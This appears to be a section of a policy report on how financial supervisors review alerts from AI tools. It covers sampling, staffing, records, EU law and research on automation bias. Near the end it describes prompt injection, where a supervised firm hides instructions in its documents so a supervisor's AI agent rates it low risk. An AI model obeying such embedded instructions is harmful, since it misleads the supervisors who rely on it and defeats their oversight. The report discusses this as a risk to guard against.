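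Survey answers may also depend on who fills in the form. The head of a technology unit may know that the procedure requires a review of every alert, while an inspector may know that nobody has time for it. Authorities have a reason to give the more reassuring answer, especially about a principle that all their peers endorse. Asking whether staff check alerts would probably produce nearly unanimous agreement, as it did in 2018, and provide very little information.

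### What a survey would need to ask

Asking for counts from a particular tool over a fixed period would be more informative. For example, an authority might report that its tool raised 400 alerts in a quarter, and that staff spent 300 hours opening 250 of them, of which they confirmed 60, rejected 150 and had not yet decided about 40.

Based on these numbers, staff checked about 63% of the alerts and spent an average of 1.2 hours on each one they opened. Of the 210 alerts they had resolved, 29% were correct. The other 190 were unresolved, so overall precision could be anywhere from 15% to 63%. The uninvestigated loan alerts in the earlier example left a wide range for the same reason.

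A survey of supervisors could cover many tools. Fernández and colleagues cite a catalogue of 390 suptech products, of which 304 involve AI. About 185 of the AI products (61%) are in use. Some authorities might be reluctant to publish their answers because banks could learn what goes unnoticed, but a survey could combine the results and leave out the names.

Some authorities might be unable to say how many of their alerts were false because they do not record why staff closed them. In the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, 38% of authorities identified weaknesses in data governance as a material barrier, according to the World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026). A survey should also ask whether authorities record why alerts were closed, and report those that don't separately instead of assuming that they resemble the rest.

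Even with good records, a single average for all tools would be of little use. In the studies described earlier, precision ranged from 21% for a model of distress at large European banks to 97% for Brazil's revised loan-checking models, and the time needed to check an alert must vary just as much. An inspector can settle a mistyped interest rate with one question to the lender, but may need weeks to decide whether a bank is heading for trouble. An authority could use the results to plan its own staffing only if they were broken down by type of tool.

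## How an alert is checked before a supervisor acts

In a thorough check, staff rank an alert against others, look at the data behind it, compare it with what they know about the firm, question the firm, ask a colleague for a second opinion, make a decision and write down the reason. Few alerts need every step, so the authority has to decide how much checking each type of alert should get.

### One alert from start to finish

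Suppose an early-warning tool flags a small savings bank and estimates a 30% chance of serious trouble. The bank's liquid assets (the cash and easily sold bonds it could use to repay depositors) appear to have fallen from €400 million to €40 million in one quarter.

An alert's rank determines how soon someone looks at it. The rank doesn't show whether the alert is false, and no one may ever read a correct alert near the bottom of the list. By score alone, the savings bank, at 30%, comes ahead of a very large bank at 10%. But if a missed problem is as bad as 5 needless reviews at the savings bank and 100 at the large one, the expected harm of ignoring the alert equals 1.5 needless reviews for the savings bank and 10 for the large bank, so the large bank should come first.

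An analyst then checks the data for errors. A missing zero would explain the fall, and the analyst can check for one in the other tables of the same report. If the balance sheet still shows about €400 million in cash and government bonds, the €40 million is almost certainly a typing error. This step takes minutes and catches many reporting errors. It can't catch an error the bank has copied into every table, and it can't show whether a correct figure is a reason for concern.

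If the figure is right, the supervisor responsible for the bank checks whether the file explains it. The bank may have written in May that it would transfer its bonds to its parent company and rely on a credit line from the parent instead. If supervisors assessed that plan at the time, the alert is uninformative. This check is the main way to catch uninformative alerts, and it also catches many alerts about unusual but lawful behaviour. It works less well when the supervisor has a fixed opinion of the bank. A supervisor who has long considered the bank well run might accept the letter as an explanation without noticing that it mentioned a transfer of €200 million, not €360 million.

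Asking the bank about an alert can bring out facts that the authority doesn't have. For example, a large depositor may have withdrawn money on the last day of the quarter and returned it a week later. But the bank has an interest in giving a reassuring answer, so the supervisor should ask for documents that support it. The bank's managers may also be unaware of the problem. Asking also reveals the authority's interest, so when investigators suspect fraud or insider dealing, they should secure the evidence first, because the suspect may delete messages.

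A second reader can catch slips, such as a table that the first reader overlooked, and judgements that few colleagues would share. This works best if the second reader forms an opinion before seeing the first reader's. A panel can include people who supervise similar banks and know whether those banks have also moved their bonds. But if everyone relies on the same false liquidity report, they can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

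Whoever makes the decision also has to consider whether the problem justifies any action, which filters out alerts that are correct but trivial. Factual errors are hard to catch at this stage because senior staff often see only a short summary of the case. The written record comes last, too late to improve the decision, but it can help colleagues notice a mistake that recurs across many alerts.

None of these steps can find a problem at a bank the tool did not flag. They can also add to the missed cases, because reviewers sometimes reject correct alerts. In the 2,000-firm example, the tool raised correct alerts for 16 of the 20 firms with serious problems. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the remaining correct alerts at each of four steps, about 13 of the 16 are left, and recall for the tool and the reviewers together falls from 80% to 65%. Authorities often assign second readers only to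 alerts that somebody wants to pursue. Having them also read a sample of rejected alerts would recover some of these losses.

### Checking a tool that gives reasons

Some generative tools explain their findings, which changes the reviewer's task. Prenio describes one that an authority was developing in 2025 to assess recovery plans, in which important banks set out how they would restore their finances under severe stress. The plans vary greatly in format and content. The tool checks whether each plan contains certain elements, classifies them by preset criteria, explains its findings and marks points that need further review. Supervisors make the final evaluation.

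The rationale makes it quicker to check a finding, but reviewers are more likely to hear about some mistakes than others. If the tool reports that an element is missing when it is on page 212, the bank will point this out. But the bank has no reason to complain if the tool reports that the plan includes a way to raise capital when the passage only promises to consider the matter if the need arises. Reviewers therefore need to read some of the passages behind the favourable findings, and some of the points that the tool did not mark for further review, or they will correct the false alerts without finding the missed cases.

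The authority runs the tool centrally and gives supervisors the results in an Excel file. Supervisors have no interface of their own, so they can't easily ask a follow-up question or rerun the analysis. But the authority can add columns to the spreadsheet for the reviewer's verdict and reason.

### How much of the output to review

An authority can review every output, a sample, or only outputs whose consequences exceed a set level. It can also leave the use of a tool to each supervisor's discretion.

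| Arrangement | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | Few alerts, serious consequences | Staff may rush if the queue is long |
| Random sample | Many similar alerts, cheap mistakes | Most false alerts go through unchecked |
| Only above a set consequence | Alerts that differ greatly in importance | Many small problems can add up |
| Optional use | Searching and drafting | Similar firms may receive different treatment |

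Checking a random sample of alerts is a good way to find common faults, but not rare ones. If a fault affects one alert in 20, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected alert. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only about 6%. Finding a fault this way protects the firms outside the sample only if the authority holds back the other alerts until it has seen the results.

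Supervisors who consider the results of ADAM, the Brazilian central bank's tool for checking expected loan losses, could find it difficult to review every alert. If ADAM flagged one in 1,000 of three million exposures and each alert took half an hour to check, they would need 1,500 hours, nearly a year's work for one person. They could instead review only the largest flagged exposures. If the top 300 covered 80% of the flagged money, checking them would take 150 hours. But a lender could still understate losses on thousands of small loans, so it would be sensible to also check a random sample of the remaining alerts.

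These supervisors may also have to consider results from tools other than ADAM. Boeddu and colleagues report that by 2025 the central bank had carried out about 40 proof-of-concept projects using AI for supervision, and that 10 had led to tools in regular use. Its supervision departments have also written internal guidelines for AI in supervisory work. If each tool has its own queue, an authority needs to compare alerts across queues, since the tenth alert from one tool may matter more than the first from another.

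The European Central Bank applies a consequence threshold at a later stage of supervision, to findings that supervisors have already made. In its annual report on supervisory activities in 2025, the ECB describes a new tiered approach in its main supervisory IT system, which lets supervisors prioritize severe findings and close minor ones more quickly. Banks can confirm online that they have fixed a problem. The same division between severe and minor could work for alerts from a tool.

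Optional use is easiest to defend when people have to check the output to use it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that the Federal Reserve uses AI to search bank examination documents. Most collections contain from 100 to more than 1,000 documents. An examiner who reads a search result will usually notice if it is irrelevant, but won't notice a relevant passage the search missed.

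### Data validation, inspections and enforcement

The GAO report covers seven federal financial regulators. Officials from every regulator using AI in December 2024 said that staff combined its output with other information, such as examination reports and financial data. They said that AI did not make decisions autonomously or serve as the sole source of input. (GAO's summary attributes this to "most regulators", perhaps because not all seven were using AI.) None of the regulators used generative AI for supervision or market oversight at the time.

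These statements rule out fully automatic decisions, but not superficial checks. How much checking is reasonable depends on what the authority does next.

In data validation, a supervisor usually responds to an alert just by asking the institution to check the figure. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises member-owned lenders in the United States, uses AI to predict the items in their quarterly reports. It flags figures outside the predicted range and asks the credit union to review them and make any necessary corrections. If NCUA staff do not look at the flagged figures first, this is not human review in the sense used here, because the person who checks them works for the credit union. That may be acceptable, since a false alert takes perhaps an hour of the credit union's time and has no other consequences.

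If an authority sends firms 1,000 questions a quarter and 800 concern correct figures, firms spend 800 hours confirming those figures, assuming each answer takes an hour. Staff could review a sample of the answers each quarter to find which types of question rarely uncover an error, and stop sending those.

Since June 2025, the ECB has also asked banks for the nature and root causes of significant revisions to their supervisory reports. It uses a method for identifying revisions that it shared with the large banks it supervises. In February 2025, it set up a separate channel to resolve data quality problems directly with these banks. Asking for the cause as well as the correct figure is useful because some causes are more likely to recur than others. The ECB attributes data problems mainly to misread reporting requirements, faults in banks' own systems or outside software, and operational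 or human errors. A bank that has misread a requirement will probably report the same wrong figure next quarter, while a typing error may never happen again.

When an authority uses alerts to help choose inspections, it should review every alert that could lead to a visit, because a needless inspection can occupy several people for weeks. Comparing the alert with the file is especially useful here, and a panel can weigh one possible inspection against another. NCUA does something similar in its stress tests of larger credit unions. If the AI analysis predicts that a credit union will fall below its minimum capital ratio, examiners consider the prediction together with other supervisory information before deciding on an action.

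Reviewers don't need proof of a problem at this stage, because the inspection is meant to provide it. If they reject every alert they can't confirm from their desks, they will lose many of the correct ones, particularly those about problems a firm has hidden. A reasonable standard is whether the alert still looks more worrying than the alternatives after they have considered the obvious innocent explanations.

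Alerts used in enforcement need the fullest check because a mistake could lead to an unjustified penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that its staff use AI tools to try to detect insider trading, and that subject matter experts review flagged trades to decide whether to investigate further. At that point, the alert is only a reason to look further. Before the authority accuses anyone, investigators should establish the case from messages, trading records and interviews. A second reader who hasn't seen the tool's score should be able to follow the case and find it convincing.

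### When software prepares the decision

In July 2026, the *Mills Review* from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommended that the FCA consider using AI agents, software that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The agents would sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the regulator's expectations, generate requests for information and keep logs of issues. Human supervisors would decide whether to intervene or take enforcement action.

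The review describes five levels of autonomy: Operator, Collaborator, Consultant, Approver and Observer. At the first two, agents help supervisors search, summarise, draft and check. At the Consultant level, they coordinate parts of the work and consult supervisors when judgement is needed. At the Approver level, they may prepare supervisory actions for a person to approve. The review recommends going as far as Approver but not Observer. It also defines "human-in-the-loop" as a design in which a person must review or approve outputs before anyone acts on them. This is close to this report's definition of human review, provided the person can also reject the output.

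Approval at this level would differ from the check of the savings bank because an agent would already have looked at the data, compared them with the file and drafted a letter to the bank. The supervisor would act mainly as the second reader, but with a finished letter instead of an independent opinion. If the agent had overlooked the bank's message about its bonds, a well-written letter would not reveal this. Supervisors would need to open the file themselves, at least for a sample of cases, and the time this takes would reduce the savings from using agents. Agents would also monitor firms continuously and pass on only the exceptions, so a person would rarely see the other cases.

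The FCA's current plans are more modest. The FCA says in its 2026/27 work programme that it has successfully tested generative AI for reviewing firms' documents and will begin to introduce it across authorisations and supervision. It is also investing in analytics to triage intelligence, and says its people will remain "at the heart of decision-making".

### How many reviewers the alerts require

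The tool in the 2,000-firm example raises 115 alerts. If it runs every quarter and alerts take an average of six hours to check, the authority needs 690 hours a quarter, or 2,760 a year. One person has about 1,600 hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, so the work requires about 1.7 full-time staff. Checking times can vary widely around the six-hour average. If 80 of the alerts take two hours each, the other 35 take about 15 hours each on average.

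With only one reviewer, the authority has 400 hours a quarter, enough for about 66 full checks. There isn't time to check the other 49 alerts fully, so the result depends on how the reviewer deals with the shortage.

| What the reviewer does | Alerts reviewed each quarter | Correct alerts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Picks alerts at random | 66 | about 9 |
| Starts with the highest scores | 66 | about 14 |
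| Spends 3.5 hours on each alert | 115 | 16 |

A reviewer who works faster to cover all 115 files may overlook some of the problems in them. If the faster pace means missing more than two of the 16 problems, starting with the highest scores is better. That approach also leaves time to put questions to firms, which a hurried reviewer would be most tempted to skip.

Taking the oldest alerts first works badly, although it seems fair. The backlog grows by 49 alerts a quarter and reaches 196 after a year, which is about nine months of work. By the time the reviewer gets to a new alert, the bank will have filed three more quarterly reports. It would be better to drop an old alert when a newer one covers the same bank, and to record that nobody reviewed the old one.

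Good records can reduce the shortage. A bank's figures usually change slowly, so many alerts will concern firms that the tool also flagged in the previous quarter. If 69 of the 115 are repeats, and the reviewer needs only an hour to confirm that the earlier explanation still holds, the total falls from 690 to 345 hours a quarter, which one person could handle. A mistaken explanation could survive from quarter to quarter, however, so the authority should give repeated alerts a full review periodically, perhaps once a year.

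Workloads can also grow much faster than staff numbers. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that the FCA is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for anti-money-laundering compliance, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. If the 2,000 firms in the example increased in the same proportion, the tool would raise about 309 alerts a quarter and the authority would need 4.6 reviewers instead of 1.7. The FCA has kept its budgeted headcount flat for 2026/27, but it won't necessarily face a shortage, since it may hire more people when it takes on the new businesses and many of those businesses may need little attention. An authority planning a large expansion should still estimate review hours as well as software costs.

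### Records of accepted and rejected alerts

A useful record lets a colleague understand the decision without repeating the whole check. For the savings bank, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Second quarter, score 30%, tool version 4 |
| Trigger | Liquid assets down from €400 million to €40 million |
| Evidence | Balance sheet, bank's letter of 12 May, credit agreement with parent |
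| Verdict | Correct but already known |
| Reason | Planned transfer of bonds to parent; bank later raised the amount to €360 million |
| Review | Two readers, five hours in total |
| Reopen if | Liquid assets fall below €30 million or the parent withdraws the credit line |

The last field lets reviewers close repeated alerts quickly without ignoring a real change. The tool's version and score also matter, because a later version may give a bank a different score even if the bank's figures have not changed.

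The list of verdicts should separate false, uninformative, correct and unresolved alerts. If reviewers run out of time and record unchecked alerts as false, the authority will seem to have enough staff. A fixed list of reasons, with room for a short comment, also avoids the problem Brazil's credit registry had with lenders' free-text answers.

Reviewers should have to write as much to accept an alert as to reject it. If only one decision requires a written reason, a tired reviewer can save time by choosing the other, either passing doubtful alerts on to the next stage or rejecting them.

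Reviewers should also write the reason themselves. If software agents keep the issue logs, as the *Mills Review* proposes, they may supply a plausible reason that the reviewer approves with one click, and the log will look the same whether or not the reviewer opened the file. If the savings bank asks a year later why inspectors came, the authority needs to be able to say what its staff found when they checked the alert, because the tool's 30% figure explains little.

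## The case for human review and whether reviewers catch errors

The case for human review rests on four claims: reviewers have information the tool lacks, acting on a wrong alert does harm that is hard to undo, a public authority has to give reasons for its decisions, and reviewers catch the tool's errors because they judge alerts independently. The duty to give reasons would justify some review even if reviewers caught few errors. But review makes supervision more accurate only if reviewers catch errors, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

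### What reviewers know that the tool does not

A tool works only from the data its developers gave it. A supervisor may also know that a bank's chief risk officer has just resigned, or that the bank announced a large transfer of bonds months ago.

Cybersecurity analysts, who decide which alarms on a computer network indicate an attack, depend heavily on this kind of knowledge. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 17 agreed that awareness of the network's state helps them judge whether an alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. One interviewee's team was puzzled by a surge of unusual traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another interviewee had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, apparently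 a piece of furniture. Every sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data.

Reviewers can use such knowledge only if they have access to it. Some of the analysts served government clients and could not see the network diagrams they needed because the diagrams were classified. An authority has the same problem if a central data team checks alerts without access to the supervisors' files.

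The reviewer's advantage also shrinks as the authority adds more of its files to the tool's data. A language model that can search a bank's letters may find out for itself why the bank's liquid assets fell. Supervisors would still know things that nobody wrote down. Supervisory judgement draws heavily on observing a bank's governance, culture and controls in person, according to a summary of *Suptech tools for prudential supervision and their use during the pandemic* republished by the research firm Finadium.

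### When acting on a wrong alert does lasting harm

A needless question about a figure is easy to put right. But a needless inspection can damage a bank's reputation, and if the authority wrongly rejects a candidate for a bank's board, that person may not get another chance.

Delay can also do lasting harm. Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, give the example of the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when policymakers had to act quickly on incomplete information. During a run, two days of checking may do more damage than an unnecessary call to the bank's treasurer. The risk of lasting harm is therefore a reason to review an alert before steps that are hard to reverse, but not before every step. While a reviewer checks the alert, the authority can ask the bank for daily liquidity figures, which does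 little harm if the alert is false.

### What the law requires

EU law regulates supervisory decisions but has no general rule that a person must check every alert from a supervisor's tool. The European Central Bank must give reasons for its supervisory decisions and normally has to hear the bank concerned first, although it can decide provisionally and hear the bank afterwards if the financial system is in urgent danger. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the administration, in general, to give reasons for its decisions, and national law usually places a similar duty on national supervisors. A tool's score alone is unlikely to meet this duty, so somebody has to establish the facts behind an alert before the authority decides, but not necessarily before it opens a file or asks a question.

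Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The right belongs to individuals, so a rejected board candidate could rely on it but a bank could not. EU institutions such as the ECB follow a parallel regulation.

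A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a member of staff signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an authority that rejected candidates mainly because of a tool's score could breach Article 22 even if an official approved each rejection.

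The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include some systems used in recruitment, in assessing individuals' creditworthiness and in law enforcement, but the Act does not list bank supervision as a high-risk use. A tool that flags misclassified loans or fragile banks therefore normally falls outside the requirement. Financial intelligence units are the agencies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions. The Act's preamble says that the tools they use for administrative tasks under anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. A tool that assesses evidence in a criminal investigation could still be high-risk.

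Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties on listed uses were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, so an authority with a listed tool should check which date now applies. According to the consultancy iason (2025), the ECB goes further than the list requires by aligning its own practices with the Act and requiring risk assessments for all its AI applications.

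The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this duty falls on the system's provider, although whoever uses the system controls many of the causes, such as how the organisation arranges its work. An authority that builds its own tool fills both roles and can address the causes that each controls.

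*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the human oversight requirement into a checklist, with questions such as whether more than one person oversees each case. An authority could answer yes to every question and still have reviewers who approve whatever the tool produces. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether oversight works.

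### Experiments on catching errors

No published experiment has measured how often financial supervisors recognise false alerts from their own tools. The most informative evidence on real decisions comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, for which call workers decided whether to "screen in" a family for investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave most referrals a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk referrals carried a "mandatory screen-in" label, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval.

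A software fault then changed some of the inputs to zero, and the tool displayed wrong scores. Workers could still find the correct information in the county's data system. They screened in 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label only because the score was wrong, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels.

Workers were much better at recognising scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the underestimated cases that workers screened in led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. For scores that were too high, which are more like false alerts, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest-risk group.

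These results don't give an error rate for reviewers. A family with a wrongly calculated score might still have needed an investigation, so some of the 57% were probably good decisions. The conditions were also favourable, because workers heard the original call, could look up the underlying data and had learned to screen cases before the tool existed. Experienced supervisors are in a similar position, except that much of their information comes from the bank itself. Supervisors who have always worked with a tool may find its errors harder to recognise.

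*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on reviewing court files, which is closer to checking a prospectus or a recovery plan. It covers debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court can rule for the creditor because the debtor has not responded. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, all reviewed by a person, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements studied.

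Worledge and colleagues then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews used an AI assistant that judged each requirement and quoted the relevant passages. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. They were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, but these differences could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

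The task had clearer answers than most supervisory questions, because a date is either in the file or not. Two good supervisors may disagree about whether a bank's board is too passive. The students also worked from an explicit checklist and had more than twice as much time as the court's attorneys, so a busy supervisor might do worse.

Botti and colleagues, most of them at the Federal Reserve Board, tested AI on material that supervisors use. Three financial analysts answered questions about the public disclosures of nine large European banks, either by hand or by accepting an AI tool's first answer. At least two weeks later, they returned to the questions they had answered with AI, and this time they could ask the tool follow-up questions or open the original documents.

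| Method | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 52.9% | 4.0 minutes |
| Accept the first AI answer | 58.9% | 0.3 minutes |
| Use AI with judgement | 65.9% | 1.2 minutes |

The analysts' judgement raised the accuracy of the AI answers by seven percentage points, though some of the gain may have come from practice, because they had seen the questions before. About a third of the answers were still wrong. Results varied greatly between analysts. The one who knew most about AI improved from 33% by hand to 75% using AI with judgement, while the one who knew most about banking fell from 73% to 67%. With only three analysts, this difference could easily be due to chance, but an authority should not assume that its best banking experts will also be its best reviewers of AI output.

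### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a supervisor to act on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. Reviewing alerts can prevent only the first mistake, and the bias makes reviewers less likely to catch it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

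Recent experiments suggest that a wrong answer does more harm when it comes with a good explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a wrong AI judgement together with evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unaided raters, with less than half the odds of answering correctly. Raters who saw only the wrong judgement or only supporting material also did somewhat worse, but these differences could have been due to chance.

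Showing people an AI model's two leading answers did not reliably help them catch its errors in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right, but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong was not statistically significant. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

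Both experiments support showing reviewers the underlying data first and the tool's verdict only after they have formed a view. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for alerts that could lead to an inspection or a penalty.

*Suptech tools for prudential supervision* warned in 2021 that as authorities deploy more tools, supervisors may have less incentive to exercise judgement and may rely on the tools to find problems, which could eventually create more blind spots. The paper calls for clear guidelines on the role of these tools. If a tool covers capital and bad loans but not governance, for example, supervisors may gradually stop asking about governance. Supervisors who no longer examine banks without a tool may also lose the skill to notice what it leaves out, which could make the blind spots permanent. Pedro Machado of the ECB's Supervisory Board named deskilling among five risks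 of AI in a speech that iason summarises.

### Fatigue and disuse

Reviewers can also become too sceptical. One security analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Most of these alarms had correctly detected a specified condition, such as an outdated version of the programming language Java, but the condition had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking so many alarms is tedious and can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation.

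The retailer Target suffered a major theft of customers' card data in 2013 after its security staff in Minneapolis did not act on a correct alarm that colleagues in Bangalore had passed on. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the new detection tool. The researchers did not measure how often their own interviewees misjudged alarms, and they cite an earlier study in which security analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem.

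The workload also differs. Some security centres receive more than 100,000 alerts a day, while the tool in the 2,000-firm example raises 115 a quarter. Two alerts a day are unlikely to exhaust a bank supervisor, who may still lose interest if six out of seven are false. Fatigue is a more serious risk for tools that check individual loans or transactions.

Incentives may help. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) studied how false positives and consistent rewards for scepticism affect auditors' response to warning signs, and describe the two as having opposing effects. A supervisor who spends a week on an alert and finds nothing should therefore get credit for a careful check, because staff have a reason to avoid doubtful alerts if only confirmed problems count towards promotion.

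Auditors also respond differently to tools that somebody else developed. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports an experiment in which 173 practitioners considered a scenario where a data test had found a possible sign of fraud. When the scenario presented the test as their own, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. The share was 26% when they had inherited the test, and 34% when they had inherited it with a memo explaining how its developer had built it.

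This could be a serious problem for supervisors, who often use tools that a data unit or a predecessor built. If they followed up the 16 correct alerts in the 2,000-firm example at the same rates, they would pursue about nine from their own tool and four from an inherited one. The benefit of the memo is less certain. With about 58 people in each group, an increase from 26% to 34% is only about five people. The scenario also contained a single warning sign that deserved attention, so the experiment could not show whether the more active auditors would also have pursued more false alerts.

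At the extreme, staff stop using a tool altogether. Prenio describes one authority's tool that prepares supervisors' working papers and drafts letters to financial institutions. The authority built it to automate steps that do not require judgement, but supervisors were slow to adopt it, which the authority attributes to a lack of confidence in the tool. Their caution may be sensible if the drafts contain mistakes, because correcting a poor draft can take longer than writing the letter from scratch.

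Ignoring a tool does more harm when the tool is meant to find problems. If supervisors ignored the tool in the 2,000-firm example and picked 115 firms at random, they would find about one of the 20 with serious problems, compared with 16 among the tool's alerts. Their own knowledge would help them do better than random, but probably not well enough to find 16. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely less on software after it repeats the same mistake, and that giving them some control over it can counter this. Letting reviewers mark recurring false alerts, and fixing the causes promptly, could therefore keep them using the tool.

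### How much review improves the alerts

The 2,000-firm tool raises 16 correct and 99 false alerts, so about 14% are correct. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time on both kinds passes about 14 of the correct alerts and 10 of the false ones, so about 59% of the alerts passed on are correct. The review multiplies the odds that an alert is correct, initially 16 to 99, by 9 (90% ÷ 10%).

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the cause of the alert. Suppose that 40 of the 99 false alerts come from a faulty database that the reviewer also uses. The reviewer would wrongly accept all 40 and about 6 of the other 59.

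| Reviewer | Correct alerts passed | False alerts passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 99 | 14% | 80% |
| Right 90% of the time | about 14 | about 10 | 59% | 72% |
| Same, but shares the faulty database | about 14 | about 46 | 24% | 72% |
| Tired, and rejects almost everything | 8 | 3 | 73% | 40% |

A second reader who uses the same database would help little. If both readers had to approve an alert, about 13 correct and 41 false alerts would remain, and precision would still be 24%. A second reader with good data from another source would reject most of the false alerts.

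The tired reviewer does the most damage, dismissing half of the correct alerts, but also has the highest precision. An authority that judged its reviewers by precision alone would therefore reward this reviewer.

The experiments show that precision depends heavily on the assumed 90%. With the assistant, Worledge's students rejected 82% of the court cases with the most serious defects and accepted 91% of the cases without them. If reviewers likewise passed 82% of correct alerts and rejected 91% of false ones, they would pass about 13 correct and 9 false alerts, for a precision of 60%. If they instead passed 66% of correct alerts and 57% of false ones, the rates at which Allegheny workers screened in labelled cases, they would pass about 11 correct and 56 false alerts. Precision would then be 16%, barely higher than without review. Both comparisons are inexact, because the court figures include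 only 11 seriously defective cases and a wrong score in Allegheny was not always a false alert.

### The case for less review

The best argument for less review is that reviewers can make a good tool's output worse. Worledge and colleagues' assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people given a machine's predictions still did worse than the machine. If reviewers are less accurate than the tool and have no information it lacks, their changes will do more harm than good on average. An authority should then give them better information or remove the review. This argument is more persuasive for routine document checks now, because both AI experiments on documents used models from 2024 and 2025 and much stronger ones are available.

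Review can also take more time than it saves. Checking all 115 alerts takes 690 hours, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time stops about 89 false alerts. Stopping them saves more than 13,000 hours if each would have led to a 150-hour inspection, but only 89 hours if each would have led to a question that took an hour to answer. In this example, review saves time overall only if acting on a false alert takes more than about eight hours. That threshold would be higher if it accounted for the one or two correct alerts that the reviewer wrongly dismisses.

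In their work on the Federal Reserve experiment, Botti and colleagues estimate that all 4,350 questions in the original project would take analysts 87 hours if they used AI with judgement and about 22 hours if they accepted its first answer. If the seven-point difference in accuracy held across all these questions, accepting first answers would save 65 hours but add about 300 errors, or one error for roughly every 13 minutes saved. That trade-off might be acceptable for a background survey of banks' policies, but not for evidence in an enforcement case.

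Software can be more consistent as well. Even with written guidelines and training, research assistants who annotated the Los Angeles files agreed on only 88% to 97% of judgements about the five less clear-cut requirements. Different reviewers could therefore treat two banks with the same problem differently when handling their alerts. But a consistent tool also repeats its mistakes at every bank. The Allegheny fault affected many cases at once, and workers limited the damage because they did not all follow the scores.

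According to Reuters, the 2026 Cambridge study of AI in financial services says regulators must themselves adopt agentic AI, which can act without human oversight, to match the systems they supervise. The concern is reasonable because if software at several banks starts selling the same bonds within seconds, an official who reads the alert minutes later will be too late to prevent the fall in prices.

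This is a strong argument for automatic monitoring, but a weaker one for automatic decisions about firms. An agent with no power to restrict a bank's business could still collect data, ask banks for explanations and wake the official on duty. If some emergency measures have to take effect within seconds, the authority can define them in advance, limit how long they last and have a person review them as soon as possible.

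Autonomy also creates new ways to mislead the supervisor. American Banker's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* warns of prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an AI system reads change what it does. Supervised firms write many of the documents that a supervisor's agent would read. A dishonest firm could hide an instruction in one of them to rate the firm as low risk, and if the agent closed the file on its own, a person might never check it.

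Using a second AI system as the reviewer would not necessarily prevent this. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent reviewed a classifier's fraud flags and explained why it sometimes departed from them. Its coherent explanations encouraged misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgement. Two systems may also share a weakness if they rely on the same model. Reuters reports that 69% of respondents to the Cambridge study, and 76% of those in the industry, rely on OpenAI. An authority that used the same model as a bank might therefore overlook the same mistake.

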